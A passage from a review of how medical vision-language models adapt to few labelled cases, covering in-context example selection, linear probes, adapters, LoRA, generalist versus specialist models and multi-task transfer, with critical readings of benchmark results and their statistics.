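The most favourable claim for a medical model concerns MedGPT-oss, an open model with 20 billion weights from March 2026. In *MEDGPT-OSS*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested it and five other open medical models on two tasks, giving them one randomly chosen example. In the first task, the model reads a patient's notes and a description of a clinical trial and decides whether the patient is eligible. In the second, it writes the short summary, or "impression", of a chest X-ray study. The team scored the summaries by how well their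 medical terms matched those in the radiologist's version.

| Score (out of 100) | Trial matching, no example | Trial matching, one example | X-ray summary, no example | X-ray summary, one example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGPT-oss | 48.81 | 55.60 | 47.22 | 47.25 |
| Lingshu | 52.07 | 48.91 | 43.80 | 40.27 |
| Hulu-Med | 51.01 | 47.00 | 43.14 | 41.52 |
| QoQ-Med | 45.20 | 47.41 | 41.44 | 40.71 |
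| OctoMed | 40.96 | 40.02 | 31.04 | 30.91 |
| MedGemma | 31.03 | 52.24 | 38.42 | 38.29 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that MedGPT-oss learns from examples while its rivals are often distracted by them. On trial matching, three rivals scored lower with an example, but QoQ-Med gained two points and MedGemma gained 21, three times as much as MedGPT-oss. A single example is unlikely to have taught MedGemma that much about trial eligibility. It more likely changed how the model used the four answer options, one of which, "not enough information", is never correct in this test.

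Trial matching also involves no images. On the X-ray task, the one that tests image reading, the example changed MedGPT-oss's score by 0.03 points, while the other five models lost between 0.1 and 3.5 points. Resisting a bad example is useful, and a random X-ray from another patient may well be a bad example for writing this patient's summary. But MedGPT-oss has not yet been shown to learn from an example image.

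### Retrieving similar cases

Random examples therefore look like a poor choice. The alternative is to search a bank of labelled past cases for those most like the new one. *In-context learning enables multimodal large language models to classify cancer pathology images* (Ferber, Wölflein and colleagues, 2024) gave early evidence for this approach, using GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from late 2023. With the ten most similar images of each class in the prompt, GPT-4V's accuracy rose from 56.7% to 83.3% in telling two kinds of colon polyp apart, and from 60.0% to 88.3% in finding breast cancer in lymph nodes. It also beat four small classifiers that the team trained on the same images.

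Each of those two results comes from 60 test images, so the true accuracy behind the first could plausibly be anywhere from 73% to 92%. The classifiers learned from at most ten images per class, which is very few for that kind of model. On a harder task with eight tissue types, GPT-4V reached 77.5%, compared with 96.7% for the best classifier. Ferber's team nevertheless thought their results cast doubt on the need for task-specific models.

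*In-Context Learning for Label-Efficient Cancer Image Classification in Oncology* (2025) later repeated the polyp and lymph-node tasks with GPT-4o. With ten examples, GPT-4o had F1 scores of 0.83 and 0.79 for the two kinds of polyp and 0.78 for tumour tissue, which was no obvious advance over the earlier model. PaliGemma, an open model, scored within 0.01 of GPT-4o on tumour tissue.

Retrieval also lets a model answer by counting labels, a problem that took longer to notice. If a search returns ten photographs similar to a new wound and seven are labelled "burn", the model can answer "burn" without examining any image. Martvel, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning for Wound Classification with Small Multimodal Language Models*, measured how well counting alone would work. They used a general CLIP encoder to turn each photograph into a list of 512 numbers, then ranked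 past photographs by how closely their lists matched the new one's. The top ten voted on the label, with closer matches counting for slightly more. Eleven recent open models, all of which ran on a laptop, got the same ten photographs as examples.

| Accuracy on 250 wound photographs, 10 classes (%) | No examples | Random examples | Ten similar examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, 26 billion weights | 64.8 | 65.2 | 86.8 |
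| Qwen 3.5, 27 billion weights | 58.0 | 63.6 | 86.0 |
| Qwen 3.5, 2 billion weights | 28.0 | 32.4 | 70.4 |
| Qwen 3.5, 0.8 billion weights | 12.8 | 19.6 | 32.8 |
| Vote among the ten, no language model | | | 70.8 |

Random examples helped none of the models much. Similar examples made a very large difference, but they only brought the 2-billion-weight Qwen model level with a vote among the retrieved examples' labels. Taken alone, its rise from 28.0% to 70.4% would suggest that it had learned to classify wounds. The smallest model couldn't count the labels properly.

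The larger models did improve on the vote. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen was right on 96% of the photographs that the vote got right and 62% of those that the vote got wrong. On a second, harder set of 90 photographs, it scored 63.3% against the vote's 46.7%. This does not prove that it compared the example images with the new one. It could have combined a rough count of the labels with its own reading of the new wound, which was right 58% of the time without examples. The team also split the photographs at random after removing mirrored duplicates, so pictures of the same wound may have ended up in both the example pool and the test set, where a similarity search would easily match them. Ferber's team had excluded other images from the same patient wherever the data identified the patient.

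Martvel and colleagues tried making the ten examples more varied as well. After choosing the closest match, the method scores every remaining candidate as

0.7 × (similarity to the new image) − 0.3 × (similarity to the closest example already chosen)

and takes the highest. A candidate with similarity 0.90 to the new image that nearly duplicates a chosen example (0.95) scores 0.345. One that is a little less similar (0.85) but quite different from the chosen ones (0.60) scores 0.415 and wins. This added one to four points for most of the Qwen models and tended to cost the Gemma models a little, so a hospital could not assume that the better method for one model is the better one for another.

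### Matching the examples to the question

Choosing examples by general similarity can still go wrong in medicine. A chest CT slice resembles a chest X-ray, and a normal scan resembles an abnormal one, but they may call for different kinds of answer. *MEDICL* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate way to choose examples that leaves the model itself, a 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-Med, unchanged.

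The MedICL system first labels the question with the type of image, the body region and the kind of question, such as whether something is present or where it is. It keeps only past cases with the same type of image and the same or a neighbouring region. From those it picks a varied set and puts the case most similar to the new one last, because the models are biased towards the end of the prompt. It then tests each example by hiding its answer, giving the model the other examples and checking the probability the model assigns to the hidden answer. It drops examples whose answers get a low probability. The model then answers the real question three times with different sets of examples, and the system combines the answers, adding one more round if they differ on whether anything is abnormal.

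On free-text questions from VQA-RAD, the unchanged model scored 29.7% without examples, 33.8% with plain similarity search and 43.6% with MedICL. MedICL scored 37.1% without its rule of placing the most similar example last, so ordering the examples helped about as much as choosing them by image type and region. A fine-tuned LLaVA-Med scores 61.5%. Park and colleagues argue that MedICL is more convenient, since a new department would need only a bank of cases and no retraining.

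Some of the reported gains are overstated. The team measures every gain against one version of LLaVA-Med, but another version did better without examples on PathVQA's yes/no questions, which cuts MedICL's lead there from 7.5 points to 4. VQA-RAD's official split also includes some test images in the training set, a flaw that Med-Flamingo's developers found, so a retrieval system that draws on that set could find the same X-ray with its other questions answered. This overlap probably explains little of the result, though, because MedICL still scored 41.9% when the team filled the bank with cases from the other two datasets.

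The gain is harder to reconcile with earlier tests of the same family of models. In SMMILE and *MMed-RAG*, examples made LLaVA-Med worse, whereas here even examples chosen by plain similarity search improved it. The model versions and tasks differ, and it is not yet clear which result would hold in a clinic.

MedICL's check on its own examples helps protect against labeling errors. After the team corrupted a tenth of the labels in the bank, plain retrieval fell from 33.8% to 28.1%, while MedICL fell only from 43.6% to 42.4%. But a filter that drops answers the model rates as improbable will presumably also drop some correct ones. In a bank of real cases, those would include the atypical patients whose examples would help the model most. The extra steps also raise the time per question from 2.0 to 3.6 seconds and require the model to process six times as much text and image data.

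### What a hospital would have to fix in advance

Suppose the emergency department builds a pneumothorax tool on one of these models, with examples in the prompt. Someone has to decide which past X-rays go into the example bank, who confirmed their labels, which encoder measures similarity, how many examples the prompt contains and in what order. There are 40,320 ways to order eight examples. How the question is written also matters. In *Is There Knowledge Left to Extract?* (2026), reversing the order of the options in a multiple-choice question shifted medical models' scores by up to 20 points.

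Xu's team advises matching the share of positive examples to the share among the patients the model will see, both overall and within each patient group. If one X-ray in twenty shows a pneumothorax, eight examples drawn at that rate will include no pneumothorax about two times in three. Four positive and four negative examples would show the model what to look for, but would push it towards too many false alarms. A department can find out which mix is better only by testing both on its own patients, with the exact prompt it plans to use.

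If every patient's prompt contains the same examples, the department can test one prompt. With retrieval, each patient gets a different prompt, so the department has to test the model, bank and search rule together. Adding fifty new X-rays to the bank then changes the examples for some future patients, which may change the model's answers for them even if the model stays the same. The department would have to either freeze the bank between tests or rerun a fixed set of cases after every addition.

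Retrieval also takes more labelled data than "few-shot" suggests. Martvel's models saw ten photographs at a time, but the search chose them from 1,219 labelled ones, and even the smallest bank tested on those photographs had 305. A hospital with that many confirmed cases could consider training a model on them instead. It would also need separate patients to compare possible prompts and another group for the final test. If it tries twenty prompts on the same 100 X-rays and keeps the best, that prompt's score will be partly due to luck and could easily be several points lower on new patients.

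## How well do general and medical models adapt to a few labelled cases?

A hospital with a few hundred labelled images can train a model on them instead of putting them in a prompt. Most research on training with very few cases uses CLIP-type models, which score how well an image matches a sentence, because adapting them is quick and takes little compute. These models can also classify images without any labelled cases, and the training methods build on that ability.

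### Classifying an X-ray with sentences

The image encoder of a CLIP-type model turns an image into a list of numbers, v, and its text encoder turns a sentence into a list of the same length, t. To look for a pneumothorax, the user writes a sentence for each possible answer, such as "a chest X-ray showing a pneumothorax". The model then computes the cosine similarity between the X-ray's list and each sentence's list, which is 1 if the two point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. A formula called softmax converts the similarities into probabilities that add up to 1:

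p(class c) = exp(cos(v, t_c) / τ) / Σ exp(cos(v, t_j) / τ)

The sum is over all classes j. The temperature τ is a small number learned in pre-training, and it controls how sharply the model separates similar scores. The table shows the calculation for an invented X-ray with τ = 0.02.

| Class | Cosine similarity | Similarity / τ | exp(similarity / τ) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 0.30 | 15.0 | 3.27 million | 77% |
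| Pneumonia | 0.27 | 13.5 | 0.73 million | 17% |
| No abnormality | 0.25 | 12.5 | 0.27 million | 6% |

The similarities differ by 0.05 at most, yet the model gives pneumothorax a probability of 77%. With τ = 1, the probabilities for the same X-ray would be 34%, 33% and 33%. The 77% therefore depends on the temperature as well as the image, and the formula doesn't ensure that the model is right in 77% of such cases.

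The wording of the sentences that describe each class strongly affects accuracy. In *BiomedAP* (2026), the broad medical model BiomedCLIP averaged 42.05% accuracy across 11 datasets without any labelled images, and 56.02% with an ensemble, which averages several sentences for each class. A linear probe, the simplest method that uses labelled images, reached 54.54% with two images per class and 60.49% with four, so better sentences helped about as much as two to four labelled images per class. Similarly, in *A Foundation Language-Image Model of the Retina (FLAIR)* (2023), sentences based on expert knowledge beat adaptation with five or fewer images per class on most of the tasks.

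### Linear probes

A linear probe leaves the image encoder frozen and replaces the sentence lists t_c with new lists w_c, learned from labelled images. Researchers call the new lists prototypes, because each stands for a typical member of its class. With three classes and lists of 512 numbers, the probe has 1,536 weights to train. Training adjusts them to lower the average of −log p(correct class), the same kind of penalty that Med-Flamingo's training put on improbable words. A hospital can train a probe without access to the model's weights, as long as the supplier provides the list of numbers for each image.

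The plain probe ignores the sentences, which is costly when labels are few. Shakeri, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Few-shot Adaptation of Medical Vision-Language Models*, tested a version that blends the two sources. It scores each class as

v · (w_c + α_c t_c)

where α_c is one extra trainable number per class that sets how much the sentence counts. For three classes, that makes 1,539 weights. On one set of tissue images, the blended probe trained in 4 seconds and the plain one in 43.

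Shakeri and colleagues compared methods on nine tasks in three specialties, using a separate CLIP-type model for each specialty. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy across classes so that a common class cannot dominate the score.

| Balanced accuracy (%) | No labels | 1 image per class | 4 images per class | 16 images per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides, plain probe | 48.3 | 52.1 | 69.2 | 80.5 |
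| Tissue slides, blended probe | 48.3 | 55.6 | 70.6 | 81.3 |
| Eye images, plain probe | 65.7 | 64.4 | 73.1 | 79.8 |
| Eye images, blended probe | 65.7 | 69.6 | 74.7 | 77.4 |
| Chest X-rays, plain probe | 60.4 | 46.0 | 53.3 | 60.5 |
| Chest X-rays, blended probe | 60.4 | 58.4 | 62.8 | 64.2 |

A few labelled images helped a lot with tissue slides but very little with chest X-rays. The plain probe needed 16 X-rays per class to match the result without labels, and the blended probe ended less than four points above that result. On the CheXpert task, Shakeri and colleagues report that the plain probe scored 32.4% with one X-ray per class, compared with 56.1% without labels. The X-ray model was pre-trained on CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, and two of the three X-ray tasks used test images from the same collections. The team kept the test images out of pre-training, but training on other images from those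 collections may be one reason the sentences alone did so well.

The result also depends on which images a clinic labels. With one tissue image per class, the blended probe's score had a standard deviation of about six points across five random draws of images, nearly as large as its average gain over using no labels.

### Adapters and LoRA

An adapter is a small module added to a model and trained while the rest of the model stays frozen. CLIP-Adapter passes the image's list through two new layers and adds part of the result to the original list. In Shakeri's comparison, it had about 262,000 weights to train, yet with 16 tissue images per class it scored 80.47%, the same as the plain probe. TIP-Adapter stores the lists of the labelled images and raises a class's score when the new image resembles that class's stored images, similar to the vote among retrieved wound photographs.

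More complex adaptation methods have often brought little improvement. In *Dual-Kernel Adapter* (2026), a standard adapter and a linear probe scored within a point of each other on breast ultrasound with one, four or eight labelled images per class. The paper's new adapter beat the probe by four to six points. Prompt learning, which trains the words of the text prompt as if they were weights, did badly on X-rays. With one labelled X-ray per class, a popular version called CoOp scored 37.6%, almost 23 points below the score with no labels.

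Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, changes the calculation inside the encoder itself. Each layer multiplies its input x by large grids of weights, such as W. LoRA leaves W frozen and trains two much thinner grids, A and B, whose product it adds:

output = Wx + γBAx

The number γ sets the size of the change. A 768 × 768 matrix W has 589,824 weights. At rank 2, B has two columns and A has two rows, so together they have 3,072 weights, about half a percent as many. B starts as all zeros, so the model's output is unchanged until training begins, as with the gate in Flamingo.

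*Low-Rank Few-Shot Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (Zanella and Ben Ayed, 2024) added LoRA to both encoders of CLIP and tested it on 11 sets of everyday images. LoRA beat prompt learning and adapters by clear margins, with the same training settings for every dataset. Training with 16 images for each of ImageNet's classes took 50 minutes, compared with two hours for CoOp. Unlike a probe, LoRA can change what the encoder picks up from an image, but it requires access to the model's weights. A hospital could therefore use it on MedGemma but not on a commercial model available only over the internet.

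### Gains without balanced classes or extra labels

Most of these methods have settings to choose, such as how strongly to weigh the labelled images against the sentences and how long to train. Researchers usually try many combinations on a validation set, a further group of labelled images. In *A Closer Look at the Few-Shot Adaptation of Large Vision-Language Models*, Silva-Rodríguez, Hajimiri and colleagues (2023) showed how much performance depends on this tuning. When they applied settings tuned on one set of everyday images to another, leading adapters fell up to 21% below a linear probe that started from the sentence prototypes.

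Shakeri's benchmark also used a validation set the same size as the training set, so a five-class task with "16 shots" took 160 labelled images, not 80. The benchmark also gave every class the same number of images, and collecting a balanced set takes work in a clinic. If one X-ray in twenty shows a pneumothorax, a radiologist has to read about 80 to find four positive examples.

Silva-Rodríguez, Shakeri and colleagues (2025) removed both advantages in *Few-Shot, Now for Real*. They used nine tasks on tissue slides, eye photographs and chest X-rays, with fixed settings and no validation set. They drew an average of four labelled images per class in three ways. The balanced draw took exactly four from each class. The second drew randomly, based on how common each class was, but guaranteed at least one image of each. The third was completely random, so a rare disease could have no images. The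 table shows balanced accuracy, averaged over the specialties and 20 random draws.

| Balanced accuracy (%) | Balanced draw | Random, at least one per class | Completely random |
|---|---|---|---|
| No labels | 50.1 | 50.1 | 50.1 |
| Linear probe, started from the sentences | 59.0 | 55.3 | 54.4 |
| Blended probe | 58.0 | 56.1 | 53.9 |
| CLIP-Adapter | 60.2 | 57.2 | 56.2 |
| TIP-Adapter | 60.8 | 37.4 | 37.7 |
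| SS-Text+ | 63.0 | 61.1 | 60.2 |

The linear probe's gain over using no labels fell by about half, from 8.9 points to 4.3. On eye photographs, both probes did slightly worse than using no labels. TIP-Adapter did far worse than no adaptation, probably because a class with many stored images gets a higher total similarity score than a class with one or none.

SS-Text+, which Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues proposed, kept a gain of 10.1 points. It computes each prototype directly by adding the labelled images' lists to the sentence's list, and gives the images more weight when a class has more of them. A class with no images uses only its sentence. The method then moves the prototypes slightly apart. It improved accuracy on tissue slides from 61.7% to 75.0%, on chest X-rays from 31.8% to 44.0%, and on eye photographs from 56.8% to 61.7%. Few-shot learning therefore still improves accuracy under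 realistic conditions, but the choice of method matters more than the balanced comparison suggests, where most methods are within about three points of each other.

Class imbalance does most harm to the classes doctors most worry about missing. In *Gated Prototype Transfer for Zero-Support Medical Vision Language Model*, Fazal (2026) drew 50 random samples, averaging one image per class, from retinal photographs graded for diabetic eye disease. The two most serious grades, severe and proliferative retinopathy, were missing from every sample. Fazal's remedy adjusts the missing classes using the changes that labelled images made to related classes. It raised sensitivity by 5.23 points for the missing grades and lowered it by 1.20 points for the others.

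Unlabelled images can also help, and hospitals have plenty of them. *Semi-Supervised Few-Shot Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu, 2026) extended SS-Text+ to guess labels for 24 unlabelled images per class, while keeping the class proportions close to those in the labelled images. Across 12 tasks, this added 10.9 points with one labelled image per class but only 0.3 points with 16. The new method did about as well with one labelled image per class as SS-Text+ did with four.

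On a few tasks, every method did poorly. Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu measured how well the encoder's outputs separate the true classes, and found that the methods' accuracy closely followed this separation. If the encoder's outputs for mild and severe disease are almost the same, a probe that uses them can do little to distinguish the two, however carefully a clinic chooses its examples.

More labels do not necessarily solve the class imbalance problem. *PRiSM* (Baklouti, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) varied the class mix on general images and found that leading methods lost more accuracy when they had more labelled images. The training mix could differ from the test mix, which could also happen when a hospital collects its examples in one department and uses the model in another.

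### Checking the adapted model

Suppose the emergency department labels 18 X-rays, uses eight to adapt a model and holds out ten to test it. The model gets eight of the ten right. A standard formula for the 95% interval around a proportion p, measured on n cases, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For p = 0.8 and n = 10, this gives (0.992 ± 0.314) / 1.384, or about 49% to 94%. The model could be no better than a coin toss or good enough to be very useful. The gains in *Few-Shot, Now for Real* were mostly between 4 and 10 points, so ten X-rays are too few to tell whether adapting the model helped.

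Ten X-rays are also too few to choose between methods. If one method has a true accuracy of 80% and another 70%, and their errors are independent, the worse one will match or beat the better one on ten X-rays about 40% of the time. With 80 correct out of 100 X-rays, the 95% confidence interval for accuracy narrows to between 71% and 87%, but a clinical validation would need many more X-rays.

If one X-ray in twenty shows a pneumothorax, a test set of ten random X-rays will contain none about 60% of the time, and then it can't be used to measure how well the model finds one. Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues found that extra labelled images improved the model more when they were used for training than when they were used for validation to choose settings. A department that uses its extra labelled images for training gets a better model, but it can't tell how good the model is unless it also sets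 some aside for testing.

### General models against medical ones

A hospital also has to choose which model to adapt. *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (Zhong, Jin and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 models on 12 datasets, six for diagnosis and six for answering questions about images. It uses "specialist" for VLMs trained mainly on medical data, including broad ones such as MedGemma, and "generalist" for those trained on general data. Most of its comparisons are between models from the same family, such as CLIP and BiomedCLIP or Gemma 3 and MedGemma.

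They tested the models off the shelf, after light adaptation, on unfamiliar types of image, and inside agentic systems, where several copies of a model take different roles and discuss the answer. Light adaptation meant a linear probe for diagnosis and, for question answering, LoRA plus training of the component that connects the image encoder to the language model. They used a statistical model to estimate the average gap between general and medical models, allowing for differences between datasets and model families. In the table, a positive number means the general models did better. Points are AUC × 100 for diagnosis and the percentage of correct answers for question answering.

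| General minus medical, in points (95% interval) | Diagnosis | Question answering |
|---|---|---|
| Both off the shelf | −4 (−11 to 3) | −7 (−12 to −1) |
| Adapted general against unadapted medical | +18 (5 to 31) | +9 (3 to 14) |
| Both adapted, unfamiliar types of image | +5 (−1 to 11) | +6 (0 to 11) |

Medical training gave a clear advantage only for off-the-shelf question answering. For diagnosis, the medical models were slightly ahead on average, but the interval for the difference includes zero and the lead varied across datasets. On two of the diagnosis datasets, only the best medical model beat the general ones.

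The 18-point lead for adapted general models is the most striking result, but the medical models in that comparison had not been trained on the task. A hospital with labelled cases could adapt the medical model too. For familiar types of image, Zhong and colleagues describe no pooled comparison in which both kinds of model were adapted.

Their adaptation changed few weights, but it used each dataset's whole training set, from 364 eye photographs to the 223,414 chest X-rays in CheXpert. On CheXpert, the general models' average AUC rose from 50.4%, no better than guessing, to 84.5%. On the smallest set, the adapted general models averaged 77.9% and the best unadapted medical model scored 75.9%, but the test had only 56 images. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark cannot show how many labels a general model needs to catch up. The results therefore support adapting a general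 model when a hospital has a large labelled collection, but they do not establish that 8 or 16 cases per class would be enough.

For question answering, the team also used VQA-RAD's flawed official split, which gives an advantage to any model that trained on it, though VQA-RAD is only one of six datasets.

When both kinds of model were adapted to unfamiliar types of image, general models scored about five or six points higher than medical ones. The lead in diagnosis could be due to chance, and the lead in question answering is only just statistically significant. The results still count against the idea that medical training prepares a model for any medical image. Zhong and colleagues suggest that such training may make a model better on familiar image types but narrow the range it handles well. However, they defined "unfamiliar" by type of image and did not examine changes of scanner, hospital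 or patient population.

General and medical models differed by one or two points in how much they benefited from the two agentic systems tested, with intervals of about six points on either side. The gains were small overall, and the older LLaVA models got worse, inventing steps of reasoning and losing track of long discussions. The team recommends building such systems on much larger general models trained to reason, but did not test the systems with any models that large.

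Zhong and colleagues warn hospitals and regulators not to accept the "specialist" label as evidence that a model is suitable for clinical use. They recommend asking what the model is intended for, what data its developers validated it on, which benchmark data it may have trained on, and how much local adaptation it needs.

Even medical models' off-the-shelf advantage in question answering may depend on how researchers write the prompts. *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024) compared medical vision-language models with the general models they came from, using the prompt that worked best for each model. The medical versions almost always tied with the originals, both without examples and with three examples in the prompt. Some test sets were small, so the comparison could have missed a modest advantage.

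### What 705 adaptation studies show

*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) reviews 705 studies, published up to 1 August 2026, in which researchers modified a pre-trained model for medical images. It includes LoRA, adapters and full fine-tuning, but uses ordinary linear probes mainly for comparison.

Phuntsho and colleagues rated none of the 705 studies as high-strength evidence, 655 as moderate and 50 as low, and had at least some concerns about bias in all of them. Only 173 studies (24.5%) had a confirmed external validation, a test on patients from an independent source that supplied no training data. Ten (1.4%) reported on calibration or uncertainty. Calibration is the match between a model's stated probabilities and how often it is right, so checking it would show whether a hospital could rely on a figure like the 77% for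 pneumothorax. Phuntsho and colleagues caution that the lack of high-strength evidence does not mean that every study is weak or that all methods are equal.

The reviewers also found no consistent ranking of methods among the 473 studies with controlled comparisons. Changing more weights sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. In one CT comparison they describe, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues trained 68,100 weights with LoRA and 62.1 million with full fine-tuning. LoRA did slightly worse than full fine-tuning with one labelled scan and slightly better with ten or thirty. Nouyed and colleagues (2026) retrained only the last two blocks of two encoders. MedSigLIP's accuracy barely changed, from 94.4% when frozen to 94.8%, but the accuracy of RETFound, a retinal model, fell from 86.8% to 77.1%.

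Full fine-tuning can do better than training a classifier on frozen features when labels are plentiful. Using all their labelled data, Pai and colleagues (2024) reported a balanced accuracy of 0.804 after fully fine-tuning a CT model and 0.779 for a classifier on the original model's frozen features. But the fine-tuned model lost more accuracy as they reduced the number of labels.

Results at one hospital may not hold at another. Enda and colleagues (2026) adapted a tissue-slide model to brain tumours. Full fine-tuning and a linear probe on frozen features did about equally well on local patients, but the linear probe did better on patients from an outside collection.

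## Does training on many medical tasks carry over to new ones?

A hospital that adapts a model with its own labelled cases has to do so again for every new task. Developers of generalist models hope to avoid this by training one model on so many medical tasks that it can also handle tasks it wasn't trained on. Discussions of this hope often mix three claims that need different evidence.

Breadth means that one model can do many tasks it trained on. Transfer means that training on one task changes how well the model performs another, either improving it (positive transfer) or making it worse (negative transfer). Generalisation means that the model can do a task it never trained on. Suppose a model trained to find pneumothorax and rib fractures. If it can find both, it has breadth. If the fracture training made it better at finding a pneumothorax, that is positive transfer. If it can spot a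 misplaced feeding tube, which nobody trained it to do, it generalises.

Google's Med-PaLM M, from 2023, was an early attempt to support all three claims. Much stronger models have replaced it, but its developers published separate results for each.

### Fourteen tasks in one model

Tu, Azizi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Generalist Biomedical AI*, assembled MultiMedBench, a benchmark of 14 tasks with over a million examples from 12 public datasets. The tasks include answering exam questions, summarizing radiology reports, answering questions about radiology and pathology images, writing chest X-ray reports, and classifying X-rays, mammograms and skin lesions. Another task is genomic variant calling, which means finding where a person's DNA differs from a reference sequence. The team treated it as sorting images into three classes.

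The developers started from PaLM-E, a general vision-language model that Google originally built for robots, and fine-tuned all its weights on a mixture of the 14 tasks. Larger datasets supplied more of the training examples, but every batch contained at least one example from each task. The model gave all its answers in text, so it classified skin lesions by answering a multiple-choice question with six possible diagnoses.

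For most tasks, the prompt also contained one worked example, with a text placeholder instead of its image. Omitting the image saved computation and avoided interference between two images, but the example could then show the model only what an answer should look like, not what a disease looks like. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that this design is not ideal for in-context learning. Med-Flamingo, by contrast, received the example images too.

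| Score (%) | Best earlier result | PaLM-E, no medical training | Med-PaLM M, best of three sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| US licensing exam questions, accuracy | 86.5 | 28.8 | 69.7 |
| Questions about radiology images (Slake-VQA), word overlap with the reference | 78.6 | 52.7 | 92.7 |
| Chest X-ray reports, F1 for 14 findings | 44.2 | 15.4 | 53.6 |
| Chest X-ray reports, similarity to the radiologist's wording | 49.5 | 3.5 | 26.2 |
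| Chest X-ray classification, AUC × 100 | 81.3 | 51.5 | 79.1 |
| Mammogram classification (VinDr-Mammo), AUC × 100 | 64.5 | 51.5 | 71.8 |
| DNA insertions and deletions, F1 | 99.4 | 53.0 | 97.0 |

Med-PaLM M beat the best earlier result on 5 of the 12 tasks that had a comparable one. Tu and colleagues call it competitive on the rest, which is generous for the exam questions, where it was 17 points behind Med-PaLM 2, a text-only medical model. Its chest X-ray reports are harder to judge because they named the right findings more often than earlier systems' reports, but their wording was less like the radiologists'.

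The last column gives the best score for each task from three models of different sizes, so no single model achieved all of these results. The 84-billion-weight model wrote the best chest X-ray reports but scored only 46.1% on the licensing questions. The 562-billion-weight model scored 69.7% on those questions but was slightly worse at the reports. The test cases came from the same datasets as the training cases. The results therefore suggest that the models can handle many tasks on familiar data, and they clearly improve on PaLM-E's results for all 14 tasks.

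Four thoracic radiologists in India also ranked four versions of the findings for each of 246 chest X-rays, without knowing who wrote them. One version was the original radiologist's and the others came from the three sizes of Med-PaLM M. The radiologists preferred the 84-billion-weight model's version to the original in 40.5% of cases, and the other two models' versions in 34.1% and 32.0%. The 95% interval around 40.5% is about 35% to 47%, so the original reports still did better overall. The comparison also excluded studies whose original reports mentioned several views or earlier examinations, which are an ordinary part of a radiologist's work.

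### Why a bigger language model did not read images better

Comparing the model's three sizes helps to locate its weak point, because both the language model and the image encoder grew from the smallest size to the middle one, but only the language model grew from the middle to the largest.

| | 12 billion weights | 84 billion weights | 562 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion |
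| Image encoder | 4 billion | 22 billion | 22 billion |
| Licensing exam questions, accuracy (%) | 29.2 | 46.1 | 69.7 |
| Questions about radiology images (VQA-RAD), F1 (%) | 50.7 | 59.9 | 62.1 |
| Mammogram classification (VinDr-Mammo), AUC × 100 | 66.3 | 71.8 | 71.4 |
| Skin lesions, F1 (%) | 78.4 | 84.3 | 77.0 |
| Chest X-ray reports, F1 for 14 findings (%) | 51.4 | 53.6 | 51.6 |

The exam scores kept rising as the language model grew, but the scores for mammograms and skin lesions levelled off or fell once the encoder stopped growing. Tu and colleagues conclude that the encoder was probably the bottleneck. The largest model also had fewer training steps, which could explain the pattern too, as could the image size. The team shrank every image to 224 by 224 pixels, which may remove the small calcium deposits on a mammogram before they reach the encoder, and a larger language model could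 not recover them.

### Positive and negative transfer

Tu and colleagues tested transfer by retraining the 84-billion-parameter model without the chest X-ray classification task and comparing it with the model trained on all the tasks. If learning to classify X-rays helps the model write reports, its reports should be worse without that training.

The F1 score for the 14 findings fell only slightly, from 53.56% to 52.94%, and the other eight measures of report quality fell by similarly small amounts. The team presents this as evidence of positive transfer. However, it compared only one model of each kind and gave no confidence intervals, so training the same model twice might produce a difference of the same size.

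The effect on classification itself was larger, but mixed. Without classification training, AUC fell from 78.35% to 73.88%, but macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the five conditions, rose from 36.83% to 43.97%. Classification training improved how well the model ranked patients, which AUC measures, but it may have made the model answer "yes" too rarely or too often, which lowers F1. The model without that training had still learned to write reports on X-rays from the same collection. Those reports name the same abnormalities, so classifying the X-rays was hardly a new task.

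Negative transfer can arise from the mathematics of training. For each task, training computes a gradient, a list with one number per weight that gives the direction in which the task's error rises. A training step moves the weights the opposite way. If g_A and g_B are the gradients of two tasks and η is the step size, a step for task A changes task B's error by about

−η × (g_A · g_B)

where the dot means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the results. Take a model with two weights, g_A = (2, −1), g_B = (−1, 1) and η = 0.01. The product is −2 − 1 = −3, so the step for task A raises task B's error by 0.03. Training on both tasks at once does not fix this, because the combined gradient is (1, 0). That step lowers A's error by 0.02 and raises B's by 0.01. *CRLoMTL* (2026) gives a negative product as a common sign of conflict between tasks, and also lists unequal amounts of data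 and unequal difficulty as causes of negative transfer.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Stage Mixture-of-LoRA for Multi-Task Medical Vision-Language Learning*, ran into this problem when they adapted MedGemma 1.5 to the six tasks of FLARE 2026, a public competition. They used LoRA, which trains small additions to a frozen model. In one version, all six tasks shared the same addition, and in another, each task had its own, trained separately. Comparing the two versions directly tests transfer.

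| | Shared by all six tasks | Separate for each task |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing one diagnosis, public test images (balanced accuracy) | 0.555 | 0.598 |
| Choosing one diagnosis, hidden test images (balanced accuracy) | 0.783 | 0.757 |
| Listing several diagnoses, public test images (F1) | 0.608 | 0.589 |
| Locating lesions (F1) | 0.201 | 0.114 |
| Writing reports (quality score) | 0.856 | 0.870 |
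| Counting cells (average error, lower is better) | 275.6 | 287.0 |

Joint training made the model better at locating lesions and slightly worse at writing reports. For choosing one diagnosis, it lowered performance on the public images and raised it on the hidden ones, so whether it helped depended on which patients were in the test. Chen and colleagues also observed that making the model better at choosing a single diagnosis often made it worse at listing several.

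The proposed solution combines a shared addition with one for each task, then freezes the shared part and trains the others separately. This raised the F1 score for locating lesions from 0.134 to 0.273, although Qwen2.5-VL, a general model with one shared addition, scored 0.640. The system must also be told in advance which of the six tasks to perform so that it can switch on the right addition, and it has no task-specific addition for a new task.

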